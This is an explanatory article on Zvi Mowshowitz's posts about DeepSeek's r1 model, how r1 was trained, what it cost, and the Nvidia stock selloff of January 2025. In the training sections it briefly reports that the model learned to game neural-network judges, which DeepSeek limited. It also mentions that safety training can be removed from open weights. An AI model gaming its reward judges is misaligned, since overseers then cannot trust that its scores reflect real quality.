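# Zvi Mowshowitz's posts on the DeepSeek selloff of January 2025

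## DeepSeek's models and Mowshowitz's first reading of them

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that develops large language models and publishes them with open weights, so anyone can download, run and alter them. On 20 January 2025 it released r1, a reasoning model, which is a language model trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. A week later DeepSeek's free app, running r1, topped the US App Store, and the chip designer Nvidia lost about 17% of its value in a day. Zvi Mowshowitz, an American newsletter writer, responded with three posts, *DeepSeek: Panic at the App Store*, *DeepSeek: Lemon, It's Wednesday* and *DeepSeek: Don't Panic*. He argued that r1 was very good and that people had misunderstood its cost. He saw no reason in this to sell chip stocks or to drop the US export controls, which limit the advanced chips and chip-making tools that companies may sell to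 China.

Mowshowitz writes *Don't Worry About the Vase*, which he describes as primarily a blog about AI, with a long weekly update and usually five posts a week. Much of a typical post consists of other people's tweets and papers, with his comments in between. He covers both what the models are useful for and the risk that AI ends in catastrophe. He thinks that if nobody steers the development of AI, everyone will probably die, and he favours strong export controls. When he told readers not to panic in January 2025, he was talking about r1, not AI in general.

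### v3, the model underneath

DeepSeek built r1 on v3, a general language model released in December 2024. v3 is a "mixture of experts", which means that large parts of the network consist of many small sub-networks, and the model uses only a few of them for each token (a word or a piece of one). According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), v3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, so it needs much less computing to run than its size suggests. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, using 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which were designed to comply with the export rules of the time. DeepSeek put the computing cost of that run at about $5.6 million.

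Mowshowitz reviewed the model on 31 December, in *DeepSeek v3: The Six Million Dollar Model*. He called it clearly the best open model and the best at its price, but he did not believe the benchmark tables that put it level with Claude Sonnet, then Anthropic's leading model for everyday work. He placed it nearer to OpenAI's GPT-4o, based on users' reports and smaller private tests. The model came 22nd on one of those tests, AidanBench, which measures whether a model can keep producing varied answers that still make sense. He took this as a real weakness that ordinary benchmarks would miss, or even reward, since most only count right answers.

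The review also contains the earliest form of his argument on chips. Mowshowitz wrote that a shortage of computing had clearly held DeepSeek back and had forced its engineers to become more efficient than they would otherwise have been. He took this as a reason to keep export controls strong, though many people would take it as a sign that the controls had backfired.

### How DeepSeek made r1

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. DeepSeek later revised and expanded the paper, and the figures below are from the revision. The researchers began with the base version of v3, which had been trained on trillions of tokens but not yet taught to behave as an assistant. They gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and instructed it to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. Then they applied reinforcement learning,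 which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that is rewarded.

DeepSeek gave the model an accuracy reward for a correct answer and a format reward, of equal weight, for putting its reasoning inside the tags. A program could check the answer by comparing a number with the known solution or by running submitted code against test cases. Neither reward depended on the quality of the reasoning. The team also avoided using a second neural network as the judge, because it had found that in long training runs the model learns to exploit such a judge's mistakes.

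For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and the training algorithm, called GRPO, scored each one against the rest of its group:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and, leaving format aside, score 1 point each, while the other 12 score 0. The average is 0.25, which gives each right answer an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to produce text like the right answers and less likely to produce text like the wrong ones. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. To keep training stable, there is a limit on how much any single update counts and a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model, which the team replaced every 400 steps.

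Training for 10,400 steps produced r1-Zero. Over that training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer, though the training did not reward length. Late in training it began to write "wait" in the middle of a solution and go back over its steps, which the researchers called an "aha moment". Mowshowitz was less struck by this than many readers were. He pointed out that the base model's training text is full of the usual problem-solving techniques, so rewarding right answers should bring them out. In their revision, Guo and colleagues agree with at least the first part of this, saying that v3's training text contained a great deal of worked reasoning.

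r1-Zero was unpleasant to use. It mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought (the written working before the answer), its text was hard to read, and it was weak at things like writing. So DeepSeek went back to the v3 base model and trained it again in four stages.

1. The team collected a few thousand starting examples. They took r1-Zero's solutions, kept those that were correct and readable, and had human annotators and v3 rewrite them in a natural, first-person style. Then they trained the base model to imitate them.
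2. They ran reinforcement learning again with the same kind of rewards, plus one for keeping to a single language. This last reward slightly lowered performance, and they accepted the loss for the sake of readability.
3. They had the resulting model answer a large set of problems, several times each, and kept only the correct answers, about 600,000 in all. To these they added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other general tasks, partly from v3's own training data. They trained the base model on the whole collection.
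4. A last round of reinforcement learning mixed the checkable problems with general requests. For the general ones the team did use neural networks as judges of helpfulness and harmlessness, but only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, since more than that led the model to game them.

The scores after each stage show the effect of the extra work. AlpacaEval 2.0 is a test in which another language model compares answers to open-ended requests.

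| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (% won) |
|---|---|---|
| r1-Zero | 77.9 | 24.7 |
| After stage 1 | 59.0 | 50.1 |
| After stage 2 | 74.0 | 55.8 |
| After stage 3 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| After stage 4 (r1) | 79.8 | 87.6 |

Nearly all of r1's mathematical ability was already present in r1-Zero. The four training stages produced a model people would want to talk to, and the starting examples temporarily made it worse at mathematics.

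DeepSeek also made six small models by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It trained open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, on the same 800,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. The smallest can run on a laptop.

r1 was built on v3, but according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the chat version of v3 had also learned some of its reasoning from a model in the r1 series. Since v3 came out a month before r1, DeepSeek probably had working versions of r1 well before its release. Verdict, a technology news site, mentions a preview in November 2024.

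### "A notch below o1"

Mowshowitz's first post on the new model, *On DeepSeek's r1*, came out the week the model was released. The main comparison was with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, which until then had no serious rival. Mowshowitz judged r1's answers to be slightly worse than o1's, and further behind those of o1 Pro (a more expensive version) and the o3 models that OpenAI was about to release.

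DeepSeek's own results look a little better than that. Guo and colleagues report that r1 scored 79.8% on the AIME against o1's 79.2%, and that the two were nearly equal in competitive programming. But o1 led by 75.7% to 71.5% on graduate-level science questions, by 61.7% to 53.3% on code editing, and by 47.0% to 30.1% on SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts. Mowshowitz had seen several people say that o1 knew more about the world, but wrote that he hadn't met a case himself. The SimpleQA gap suggests they were right. In Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous answers, r1 tied for first with o1 and a Google model on 24 January, after the site adjusted for style.

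Mowshowitz did little testing himself. He gave r1 a game theory puzzle that another user said it had solved, and it made an error, accepted the correction, then repeated the error. He relied mostly on others' reports, including those of the pseudonymous commentator Teortaxes, who admired DeepSeek but still thought o1 was clearly ahead. This was limited evidence for a ranking, but his ranking matched the early consensus that Second Thoughts described in *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*, which was that r1 was mostly less capable than o1 but ahead of nearly everything else.

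Mowshowitz most liked being able to read the chain of thought, which DeepSeek showed in full and OpenAI hid for o1. *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (Willison, 2024) records the reasons OpenAI gave when it launched the o1 preview in September 2024. The company said it wanted to monitor reasoning that nobody had trained to look presentable, and it also cited competitive advantage. For questions he cared about, Mowshowitz found DeepSeek's reasoning more useful than the answer, because he could see what the model had missed and write a better prompt.

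r1's reasoning struck Mowshowitz as very normal and human, neither stupid nor special. With a good deal of hedging, he took this as slight evidence that the method would not scale far with more computing. The training history weakens that inference, because annotators had rewritten the starting examples so that r1 would sound like a person thinking aloud. In the revised paper, Guo and colleagues warn that the vivid style mostly reflects their own engineering and could lead users to trust the model too much.

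Mowshowitz also made a slip about the training. He wrote that r1-Zero learned from "pure self-evaluations", and later in the post treated r1's grading of itself as a possible step towards AI that improves itself without limit. Guo and colleagues describe how programs, rather than r1-Zero itself, checked its answers against known solutions or test cases.

### What r1 cost to use

Developers pay for these models by the token, with a higher rate for output than for input. OpenAI lists o1 at $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. DeepSeek (2025) announced r1 at $0.55 and $2.19. A job with a million tokens each way costs $75 on o1 and $2.74 on r1, which makes r1 about 27 times cheaper. People rounded this to 30, and Mowshowitz accepted the figure as largely right.

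Mowshowitz then cut his estimate of the price ratio between o1 and r1 to about 10. He reasoned that r1's customers also pay for its thinking tokens. He asked r1 what share of its output these made up and got an estimate of 60% to 80%. At 60%, a million tokens of finished answer require 2.5 million tokens of output, which cost $5.48. A million tokens from o1 cost $60, so the ratio is 11, or 7 if thinking tokens make up 75% of r1's output.

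This correction works only if o1's thinking was free. Willison noted on the day the preview launched that OpenAI billed the hidden reasoning tokens as output, and OpenAI's *Reasoning models* documentation still has the same rule. If three-quarters of o1's output is also thinking, a million tokens of finished answer cost $240, not $60, and the ratio is back at 27. A reader pointed this out in the comments under the post, quoting OpenAI's pricing page. The error made r1 look like less of a bargain than it was.

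The real ratio for a given job depends on how much each model writes. Mowshowitz's post includes one measurement of this, from the researcher Karthik Valmeekam, who ran r1 on a set of planning puzzles called PlanBench. r1 did about as well as o1-preview, the early version of o1, for a twenty-first of the cost. On the same puzzles Claude Sonnet cost a fifth as much as r1, although its tokens were several times dearer, presumably because it wrote so few of them. (It also did badly.)

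### Risk, policy and share prices before the selloff

The last third of *On DeepSeek's r1* is about danger. DeepSeek had apparently turned v3 into r1 quickly and cheaply. Mowshowitz argued that from now on, anyone who publishes a capable base model has in effect published a reasoning version too, because others can add the reasoning for a few million dollars. They can also remove any safety training, and nobody can recall the weights afterwards. The only defence he saw was that r1 wasn't yet capable enough to do the worst things, and he didn't expect that to last. It also bothered him that DeepSeek had trained r1 to be helpful and harmless but had not rewarded honesty.

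Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had written that China had roughly caught up with America in AI. Mowshowitz disagreed because r1 was not at o1's level, but he granted that America's lead now looked a lot smaller, and said that v3 had done more than r1 to change his estimate. His policy advice was almost unchanged, and he told readers to be suspicious of that. He still called for more openness from the big laboratories about what they were training, more work on making AI safe, and talks with China.

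Mowshowitz had also already commented on share prices, in reply to the financial journalist Joe Weisenthal, who had asked whether r1 should change the value of AI companies or of the firms that supply their infrastructure. Mowshowitz answered that AI companies doing something worthwhile were still priced far too low, and that r1 didn't change this except for those planning to sell cheap, generic models. He did not address suppliers such as Nvidia.

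All this was public days before the market moved. DeepSeek's announcement is dated Monday 20 January. A tweet that Mowshowitz later quoted in *DeepSeek: Panic at the App Store* puts the release on "last Wednesday", two days late. The correct date strengthens its author's argument that the market reacted slowly, since American exchanges were open for four full days, Tuesday to Friday, between the release and the selloff. The newsletter Stratechery covered r1 on Tuesday the 21st. *On DeepSeek's r1* must have followed within days, since it treats Stargate, the data-centre project that OpenAI and its partners announced on the 21st, as that week's news. By Saturday the 25th people well outside the field were discussing the company, as in a MetaFilter thread titled *How small Chinese AI start-up DeepSeek shocked Silicon Valley*.

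## The stock market selloff of 27 January 2025

The newsletter Understanding AI's *I don't believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia's stock* says that DeepSeek's app came out on 11 January and that more than a million people downloaded it over the weekend of the 25th, enough to put it ahead of ChatGPT. Technology shares were falling when American exchanges opened on Monday.

When Mowshowitz wrote *Panic at the App Store* on 27 January, Nvidia was down 11%, the Nasdaq 2.5% and the S&P 500 1.7%. Nvidia closed down 16.86%, losing $589 billion in market value, according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025); other outlets put the loss at about $593 billion. It was the largest one-day loss by any company. The previous record was $279 billion, which Nvidia lost one day in September 2024, according to Baystreet's *Nvidia's Market Cap Drops By A Record $589 Billion*. Chip,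 power and infrastructure companies with a stake in AI lost more than $1 trillion in total, according to Nukta's *US tech shares recover some losses from steep DeepSeek selloff*.

The table's figures for the makers and operators of data-centre equipment come from NBC DFW. Apple's figure comes from a tweet that Mowshowitz quoted, and the rest come from Understanding AI and Baystreet.

| Company or index | Change on 27 January |
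|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17% |
| TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips | −12% |
| Dell, Oracle and Super Micro Computer | −8.7% or worse |
| AMD, Nvidia's rival | −6% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −3.1% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% |
| Apple | +3.2% |

On Tuesday Nvidia rose 8.8%, and Mowshowitz wrote in *Lemon, It's Wednesday* that it had got half its losses back. It had regained about 43%, because the 8.8% was measured from Monday's lower price. A share worth 100 before the selloff would have fallen to 83.1 on Monday and risen to 90.4 on Tuesday, regaining 7.3 of the 16.9 points lost. Hoskins and Edwards reported in *US tech stocks steady after DeepSeek AI app shock* that some experts were already calling the selloff a possible over-reaction.

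### Why Nvidia might have been expected to rise

Mowshowitz thought Nvidia's share price had moved in the wrong direction, because he expected DeepSeek's success to increase demand for Nvidia's chips on balance.

Mowshowitz based part of his case on the timing of the selloff. Neither v3 nor r1 had moved the market when it was released, and the app was already two weeks old. The only new information was how many people were using the app, and he did not believe that anyone had already priced in the rest.

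The economic part of the case rests on the Jevons paradox. The English economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because they made steam power worth using in more places. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, applied this to AI in a late-night tweet, saying that people will use far more AI if it becomes cheaper. Stratechery took the tweet to be aimed at the market.

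Whether they then need more chips depends on how strongly use responds to price. Suppose the computing needed for each task falls by a factor of *k*, prices fall in step, and the elasticity of demand is *e* (the percentage rise in use for each 1% cut in price, when the cut is small). Then

total demand for computing changes by a factor of *k*^(*e* − 1)

With a tenfold gain in efficiency and an elasticity of 1.5, use rises about 32-fold and demand for computing about triples. With an elasticity of 0.5, use only triples and demand for computing falls by two-thirds. The paradox holds when the elasticity is above 1, and nobody in January 2025 had a good measurement of it for AI. Understanding AI cited the history of computing, whose cost has plunged for 60 years while chip companies grew because demand rose faster than costs fell.

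r1 also needs chips to run, and every token of its chain of thought takes computing. Nvidia made this point in its own defence on the day, calling r1 "a perfect example of Test Time Scaling", meaning that a model improves when it does more computing at the moment of use. People who wanted to run r1 themselves would mostly buy Nvidia hardware to do it.

Mowshowitz also noted that months earlier people had talked of AI "hitting a wall". He presumed that such news should push Nvidia's stock down, and asked how the opposite news could push it down too. This thought experiment is less decisive than it sounds, because r1 showed two things. AI was still improving, which was good for Nvidia, and reaching a given level took fewer chips than people had thought, which might not have been.

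Mowshowitz acknowledged that greater efficiency would reduce Nvidia's chip sales if AI were close to a limit on how good it can get, extra computing barely improved it, and people had a fixed set of uses for it. Efficiency would then only make those uses cheaper. He thought people who held this view were ignoring what even existing models could do. In his view, if the world had nothing better than r1 for ten years, it would still buy enormous numbers of Nvidia chips to run it.

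In the same passage, however, Mowshowitz weakens the case for a rise. He thought Nvidia would have sold every chip it could make either way, given how it set its prices. If so, extra demand would add little to its sales in the short run, and would help mainly by letting it charge more or by prolonging the boom.

Mowshowitz told readers that he already owned Nvidia shares and had bought more that day, and that none of this was investment advice. He also said he was writing fast and would refine his thoughts on the market later. He thought some decline in share prices was appropriate, because stiffer Chinese competition was bad for a range of American companies.

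### Jeffrey Emanuel's case against Nvidia

Mowshowitz's condition is about AI as a whole. Someone can reject it, expect AI to transform the economy, and still think Nvidia's shares cost too much. Jeffrey Emanuel, a software developer who had spent about ten years as an investment analyst, held this view. On Friday 24 January he published a 12,000-word essay on why one might bet against Nvidia.

Willison (2025), in *The impact of competition and DeepSeek on Nvidia*, summarises Emanuel's account of what protected Nvidia from competitors: reliable Linux drivers, CUDA, the programming system most AI engineers use, fast connections between chips, and profits big enough to fund more research than any competitor could. Emanuel saw a threat to each. New software tools let engineers write code that runs on other companies' chips. Cerebras was building single chips so large that connections between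 chips mattered less. Nvidia's margins gave everyone, including its biggest customers, a reason to compete. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Google and Apple all had their own chip projects.

Emanuel also accepted an estimate that DeepSeek had trained v3 about 45 times more efficiently than its rivals, and wondered whether the industry would need 25 or 30 times less computing as a result. That inference went much too far. Understanding AI compared v3 with Llama 3.1, Meta's biggest open model, and found that Llama had taken roughly ten times as many chip-hours to train. But the rest of Emanuel's argument doesn't depend on the efficiency estimate. Nvidia was trading at around 20 times its expected sales for 2025, so even a modest slip in growth or margins would hurt its share price.

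The essay also partly explains the delay. Slashdot's *One Blogger Helped Spark NVIDIA's $600B Stock Collapse*, which summarises a MarketWatch article, reports that Emanuel saw 35 people reading the essay the day after he posted it. Then the investors Chamath Palihapitiya and Naval Ravikant shared it with their millions of followers. Although r1 was old news by Monday, a detailed argument connecting it to Nvidia's share price was still new to most investors.

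In *Don't Panic*, Mowshowitz called the argument about Nvidia's defences a good one and said it was plausible that people overrated them. He flatly rejected the claim that the industry had bought far too much computing power. He also teased Emanuel for not betting against the stock himself.

### Uncertainty, forced selling and sanctions

Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, was optimistic about nearly everyone in the long run. He thought cheap AI would help Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and above all Meta. He explained the fall in share prices by saying that "today is the short run" and that the market was working through a shock. Mowshowitz objected that prices are supposed to reflect long-run expectations already, because investors who know that a stock is worth more than its price should buy it now.

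That is a fair reply to the one sentence, but Thompson made a better argument further down. He argued that American laboratories had taken the easy route of paying Nvidia for more powerful systems, while DeepSeek had shown that hard work on the software could get remarkable results from weaker chips. He still thought Nvidia would benefit because the same methods would do more on better chips, lower costs would increase use, and reasoning models need a lot of computing power. But the most optimistic forecasts for Nvidia now looked doubtful to him.

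A share price is roughly an average over possible futures, so it can fall a lot when investors lose a little confidence in the best one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investors see a 30% chance that a share is worth $300 and a 70% chance that it is worth $75. They should pay $142.50. If the chance of the good outcome drops to 20%, they should pay $120, which is 16% less. Nvidia's share price fell from $142.62 to about $118. The example doesn't prove that this fall was right, but it shows that a fall of that size could have been reasonable even if investors still thought Nvidia would probably do fine.

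Mowshowitz himself attributed the selloff mostly to mood. People had bought Nvidia partly because it kept going up and they were afraid of missing out, and DeepSeek weakened that feeling. Many holders had also borrowed to buy, and a sharp drop forces them to sell, which pushes the price down further. He pointed to Bitcoin, which had fallen 5.4% in 24 hours although DeepSeek had no obvious bearing on it. Forced selling fits the size of Monday's fall and the quick partial recovery, but it can't explain what started the fall.

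Fear of new sanctions might have been a reason for the selloff. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee whom Mowshowitz quoted, suggested that investors expected the US government to respond to DeepSeek by restricting Nvidia's foreign sales. CNBC quoted Joseph Moore, a Morgan Stanley analyst with a similar worry. He thought the market's reaction probably mattered more than its cause, since the reaction could lead to more export controls or dampen enthusiasm for spending. He cut his target price for Nvidia from $166 to $152 but still recommended the stock. Later that week, the stock fell about another 5% amid reports that the Trump administration was considering limits on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. Mowshowitz accepted the possible limits as a real reason for Nvidia to lose value.

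### Did traders know about the tariffs?

Late on Monday, after stocks had fallen, Donald Trump announced plans for tariffs on chips made in Taiwan, where TSMC makes Nvidia's chips. Understanding AI proposed that someone had tipped off traders about the tariffs. It admitted that it had no proof, but thought this explained the selloff better than DeepSeek did, because it accounted for why the selloff came a week after r1's release and why there was no second selloff after Trump's announcement.

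Monday's losses count against the idea that fear of a tariff on Taiwanese chips caused the selloff. TSMC should have been among the worst hit, but it fell less than Nvidia. AMD also depends on TSMC and lost only 6%, and Apple, one of TSMC's largest customers, rose. Companies that sell electricity to data centres fell hard, though a tariff would not obviously hurt them more than the chip designers. The losses look much more like the result of investors betting against spending on AI.

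At the time, Mowshowitz was "rather confident" that insider trading on Trump's tariff threat explained little or none of the fall. He argued that Trump had talked about such tariffs before, so investors already partly knew, and that the threat was probably a bluff to get TSMC to build factories in America. He didn't think it could account for a 17% fall in Nvidia's stock, which bounced back on Tuesday, when the threat was public.

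By June he was less sure, writing in *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment* that much of the market reaction might have come from insider trading on Trump's policy announcements after all. He gave no new evidence, and his January reasons for thinking otherwise still look good.

### Mowshowitz's list of causes, June 2025

The same post looks back at why r1 caused such a stir. Mowshowitz lists ten causes, which overlap a good deal:

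- People compared the computing cost of one DeepSeek training run with the whole budgets of American laboratories.
- The app was free and well designed, and it showed the chain of thought.
- It takes time to find out how good a model is, and r1's novelty made it seem better than it was.
- r1 arrived just before a batch of American releases, when DeepSeek looked its best by comparison.
- Reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that a small budget was still enough.
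- DeepSeek released the model the moment it could, with little safety testing, which made it look less far behind.
- China had been catching up, and people assumed that it would therefore soon be ahead.
- China's admirers and its fiercest critics both wanted a story in which it had caught up.
- Advocates of open models were loud, and some had ties to the administration.
- Investors understood little of this, including the Jevons paradox and the fact that running r1 takes chips.

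The first nine causes on Mowshowitz's list explain well why so many people were talking about DeepSeek. Only the last deals with why this should lower Nvidia's share price, and it omits Emanuel's case against the company. Mowshowitz also doesn't weight the causes, so readers can't tell from the list whether the panic would have happened without, say, the cost figure.

In late May DeepSeek released r1-0528, an improved version of r1, and Nvidia rose 4%. Mowshowitz used this as a test, asking why the new model didn't lower the share price if a good DeepSeek model had really caused Nvidia to lose nearly $600 billion in value in January. He considered the explanation that investors saw the modest upgrade as a sign that DeepSeek had nothing better, but thought it premature.

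Nvidia's quarterly results are a much more obvious reason for the rise in its share price than anything DeepSeek did. Nvidia published them after the market closed on 28 May, the day DeepSeek released the model, so the next day's trading was the first chance to respond to them. Revenue was 69% higher than a year before. The test is also flawed because prices respond to surprises, and by May it was well known that DeepSeek could make good models cheaply. The original r1 would have passed the same test, since Nvidia did not crash in the days after that release either.

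### Nvidia and AI spending since

In October 2025 Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion, at more than $200 a share. Someone who had bought on 27 January when it was down 11%, at about $127, was then up by some 60%. (Mowshowitz did not say what he paid.)

Nvidia's shares have since lost much of that gain. They closed at $154.57 at the start of December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Ends at $154.57 With Volume at 0.21 Times Five-Day Average* (2026), and fell 7.8% on Friday 4 December. Morningstar's *Nvidia Shares Extend Losses as Accounts, Huang Future in Focus* (2026) connects the fall to a delayed quarterly report, weaknesses in the company's financial controls and doubts about the future of its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Members of Congress had also been asking Huang whether Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Jensen Huang's Capitol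 Hill Testimony* (2026). Morningstar's figures imply a close of about $139 on 4 December, which is 17% above the low close of January 2025 and nearly 3% below the price before the selloff, given as $142.62 in California Insider's *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600 Billion in Biggest Single-Day Market Loss in History*.

The buyer at $127 looked shrewd in October 2025 but had made only about 9% by December 2026. Neither result is much evidence of whether $118 was a sensible price in January 2025. The rise reflected news from the following nine months, and the recent fall has more to do with Nvidia's accounts and management than with efficient Chinese models. In the invented example above, $120 could have been the right price whether the share ended up at $300 or $75.

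Spending is better evidence, because the pessimists had predicted that companies would buy fewer chips if they could do more with each one, and companies did not cut their purchases. In February 2025, a week after the selloff, Alphabet told investors that it would make about $75 billion in capital investments that year, mostly in data centres and other technical infrastructure. It spent about $91 billion and planned roughly twice as much for 2026. By late 2026 chips were scarce, and 24/7 Wall St. notes that mentions of chip shortages on companies' earnings calls had risen by 83%.

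This counts against Emanuel's suggestion that the industry had bought far too much computing, and Mowshowitz was right to reject it. But it doesn't prove that the Jevons paradox caused the boom in spending. Companies were also racing each other to build better models, and might have spent just as much, or more, if DeepSeek had never found its savings. The boom also doesn't settle how much of the money Nvidia keeps, which was the part of Emanuel's case that Mowshowitz had thought was good.

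## What r1 cost and how it was made

The first cause on Mowshowitz's list was that people compared the cost of one DeepSeek training run with the whole budgets of American laboratories. They based the comparison on the claim that DeepSeek had made r1 for $5.6 million, sometimes rounded to $5.5 million or $6 million. But that was the cost of v3, and DeepSeek had published the figure a month before r1 came out.

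### The $5.6 million

DeepSeek counted the hours its H800 chips spent on the run and multiplied them by $2, its assumed price for renting one chip for an hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives the hours for v3. DeepSeek did not publish the hours for r1 until September 2025, when *Nature* printed a peer-reviewed version of the r1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), with the costs in a supplement. The r1 figures below come from that version.

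| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| v3: main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| v3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| v3: training as an assistant | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **v3 in total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| r1: training r1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| r1: making the training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| r1: training r1 itself | 41,000 | $82,000 |
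| **r1 in total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

The two models together cost $5.87 million, and r1 accounts for 5% of that. In *Don't Panic*, Mowshowitz had guessed that DeepSeek spent "a few million more" to turn v3 into r1, which is roughly ten times what the final run cost. He could still be right about the whole step, because the researchers first tried their method on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, using Nvidia's older A100 chips, and the table excludes that work.

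### What the figure leaves out

All of these are final-run costs, meaning the market price of the computing in one training run. DeepSeek disclosed in its technical report that the $5.576 million excludes earlier research and trial runs on the model's design and data. It also excludes salaries and the cost of building a cluster of chips.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, shows what such a figure can miss. At one stage the developers didn't know the best learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model, so they tried four at once, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. That took 36,864 chip-hours, but a final-run cost would count only the 9,216 that produced the version they kept. The developers reported how long the work took instead of a single dollar figure.

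Mowshowitz quoted several estimates of DeepSeek's full spending. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute, pointed to the 139 technical authors on the v3 paper and thought a year of operations cost closer to $500 million, or even more than $1 billion. The writer Nabeel Qureshi guessed that the chips alone had cost over $1 billion. Mowshowitz settled on "hundreds of millions per year" and still found it very impressive that DeepSeek could compete on that budget.

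These are rough estimates of a company's annual budget, which pays for all its models, its failed ideas and the service it runs for customers, so $500 million isn't the cost of v3 either. It is fairer to compare one training run with another, or one company's budget with another's. Lambert put the big American companies' spending on AI at around $10 billion a year each, 20 times his lower figure for DeepSeek. That is a large gap, but much smaller than the one between $10 billion and $5.6 million.

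### Doubts about the chips

Some people thought the $5.6 million figure was false. A popular theory was that DeepSeek secretly had 50,000 H100s, Nvidia chips that the export rules had never allowed into China, and had used them for its models. Mowshowitz doubted this. He agreed that DeepSeek had a strong motive to lie about its costs, and he made fun of Teortaxes for suggesting it never would. But until he saw better evidence, he would keep believing that DeepSeek had done the training run on H800s for about $5.5 million.

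Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had repeated in interviews the claim that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. He corrected it in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay he published the week of the selloff. The research firm SemiAnalysis had reported that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the same generation, a mix of H100s, H800s and weaker H20s. Amodei put their cost at about $1 billion and guessed that the major American companies had two or three times as many.

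Even if that report is right, it doesn't contradict DeepSeek's figure, because a company can own many more chips than it needs for one run. The v3 run used 2,048 chips, about 4% of 50,000. Amodei himself took the $6 million at face value as the cost of training v3.

The number also fits what others know about training. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas to estimate that a model of v3's size should need about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. The estimate relies on DeepSeek's own count of training tokens. Amodei noted that outsiders can't confirm that count, although anyone can confirm the model's size.

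### How DeepSeek saved computing

v3 was cheap to train partly because it uses only a few of its sub-networks for each token. This design has a well-known problem, which is that the model may send most tokens to the same few and leave the others idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek gave each sub-network an adjustable bonus that counts only when the model chooses where to send a token. After every training step the software lowered the bonus of overloaded sub-networks and raised it for underused ones. DeepSeek kept only a very small penalty as a backstop.

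DeepSeek made two other savings by using its chips more efficiently. It ran much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the usual 16-bit ones but faster to process and smaller to store. It also wrote software that lets chips exchange data while they calculate, so they spend almost no time waiting for each other. DeepSeek also compressed the model's stored record of earlier tokens, which mostly makes v3 cheaper to use.

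Mowshowitz sensibly concluded that the savings depended on DeepSeek having built its cluster and software to suit each other. A customer who rented 2,048 H800s at $2 an hour each and started from nothing could not have trained v3 for $5.6 million.

### Amodei's argument that v3 was on trend

Amodei thought v3 was a real engineering achievement that arrived about when one should have expected it. The cost of training a model to a given level falls every year as methods and chips improve, by a factor of about 4, he guessed. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote the essay, so by then a model as good as Sonnet should have cost 3 to 4 times less. Amodei also thought v3 was weaker than Sonnet, by at least the difference that halving the computing used in training would make. So v3 should have cost up to 8 times less than Sonnet even if DeepSeek had done nothing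 unusual.

The argument amounts to a formula:

expected cost = cost of the older model ÷ (*g*^*t* × *w*)

Here *g* is the factor by which cost falls each year, *t* is the number of years between the two models, and *w* is the factor by which computing would have to be cut to explain the new model's weakness. Amodei said only that Sonnet cost "a few $10M's". If it cost $30 million, then with *g* = 4, *t* = 1 and *w* = 2, the expected cost of v3 is $3.75 million. DeepSeek's $5.6 million is higher, which is why Amodei wrote that v3 was on trend at best.

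The result depends heavily on the yearly factor. In 2020, Amodei's team estimated it at 1.68, counting only better algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put many tests on a common scale to measure how fast models improve. It found that algorithmic efficiency grew about sixfold a year, which is higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. The result also depends on the length of the gap between the models. Amodei's calculation allows about a year, but DeepSeek trained v3 in November and December 2024, and elsewhere in the essay he describes the comparable American models as 7 to 10 months older. The table uses that gap and shows what each factor implies if Sonnet cost $30 million and v3 was half as far along.

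| Yearly fall in cost | Expected cost of v3 after 7 months | After 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.68 times (Amodei's team, 2020) | $11.1 million | $9.7 million |
| 4 times (Amodei, 2025) | $6.7 million | $4.7 million |
| 6 times (Ho and colleagues) | $5.3 million | $3.4 million |

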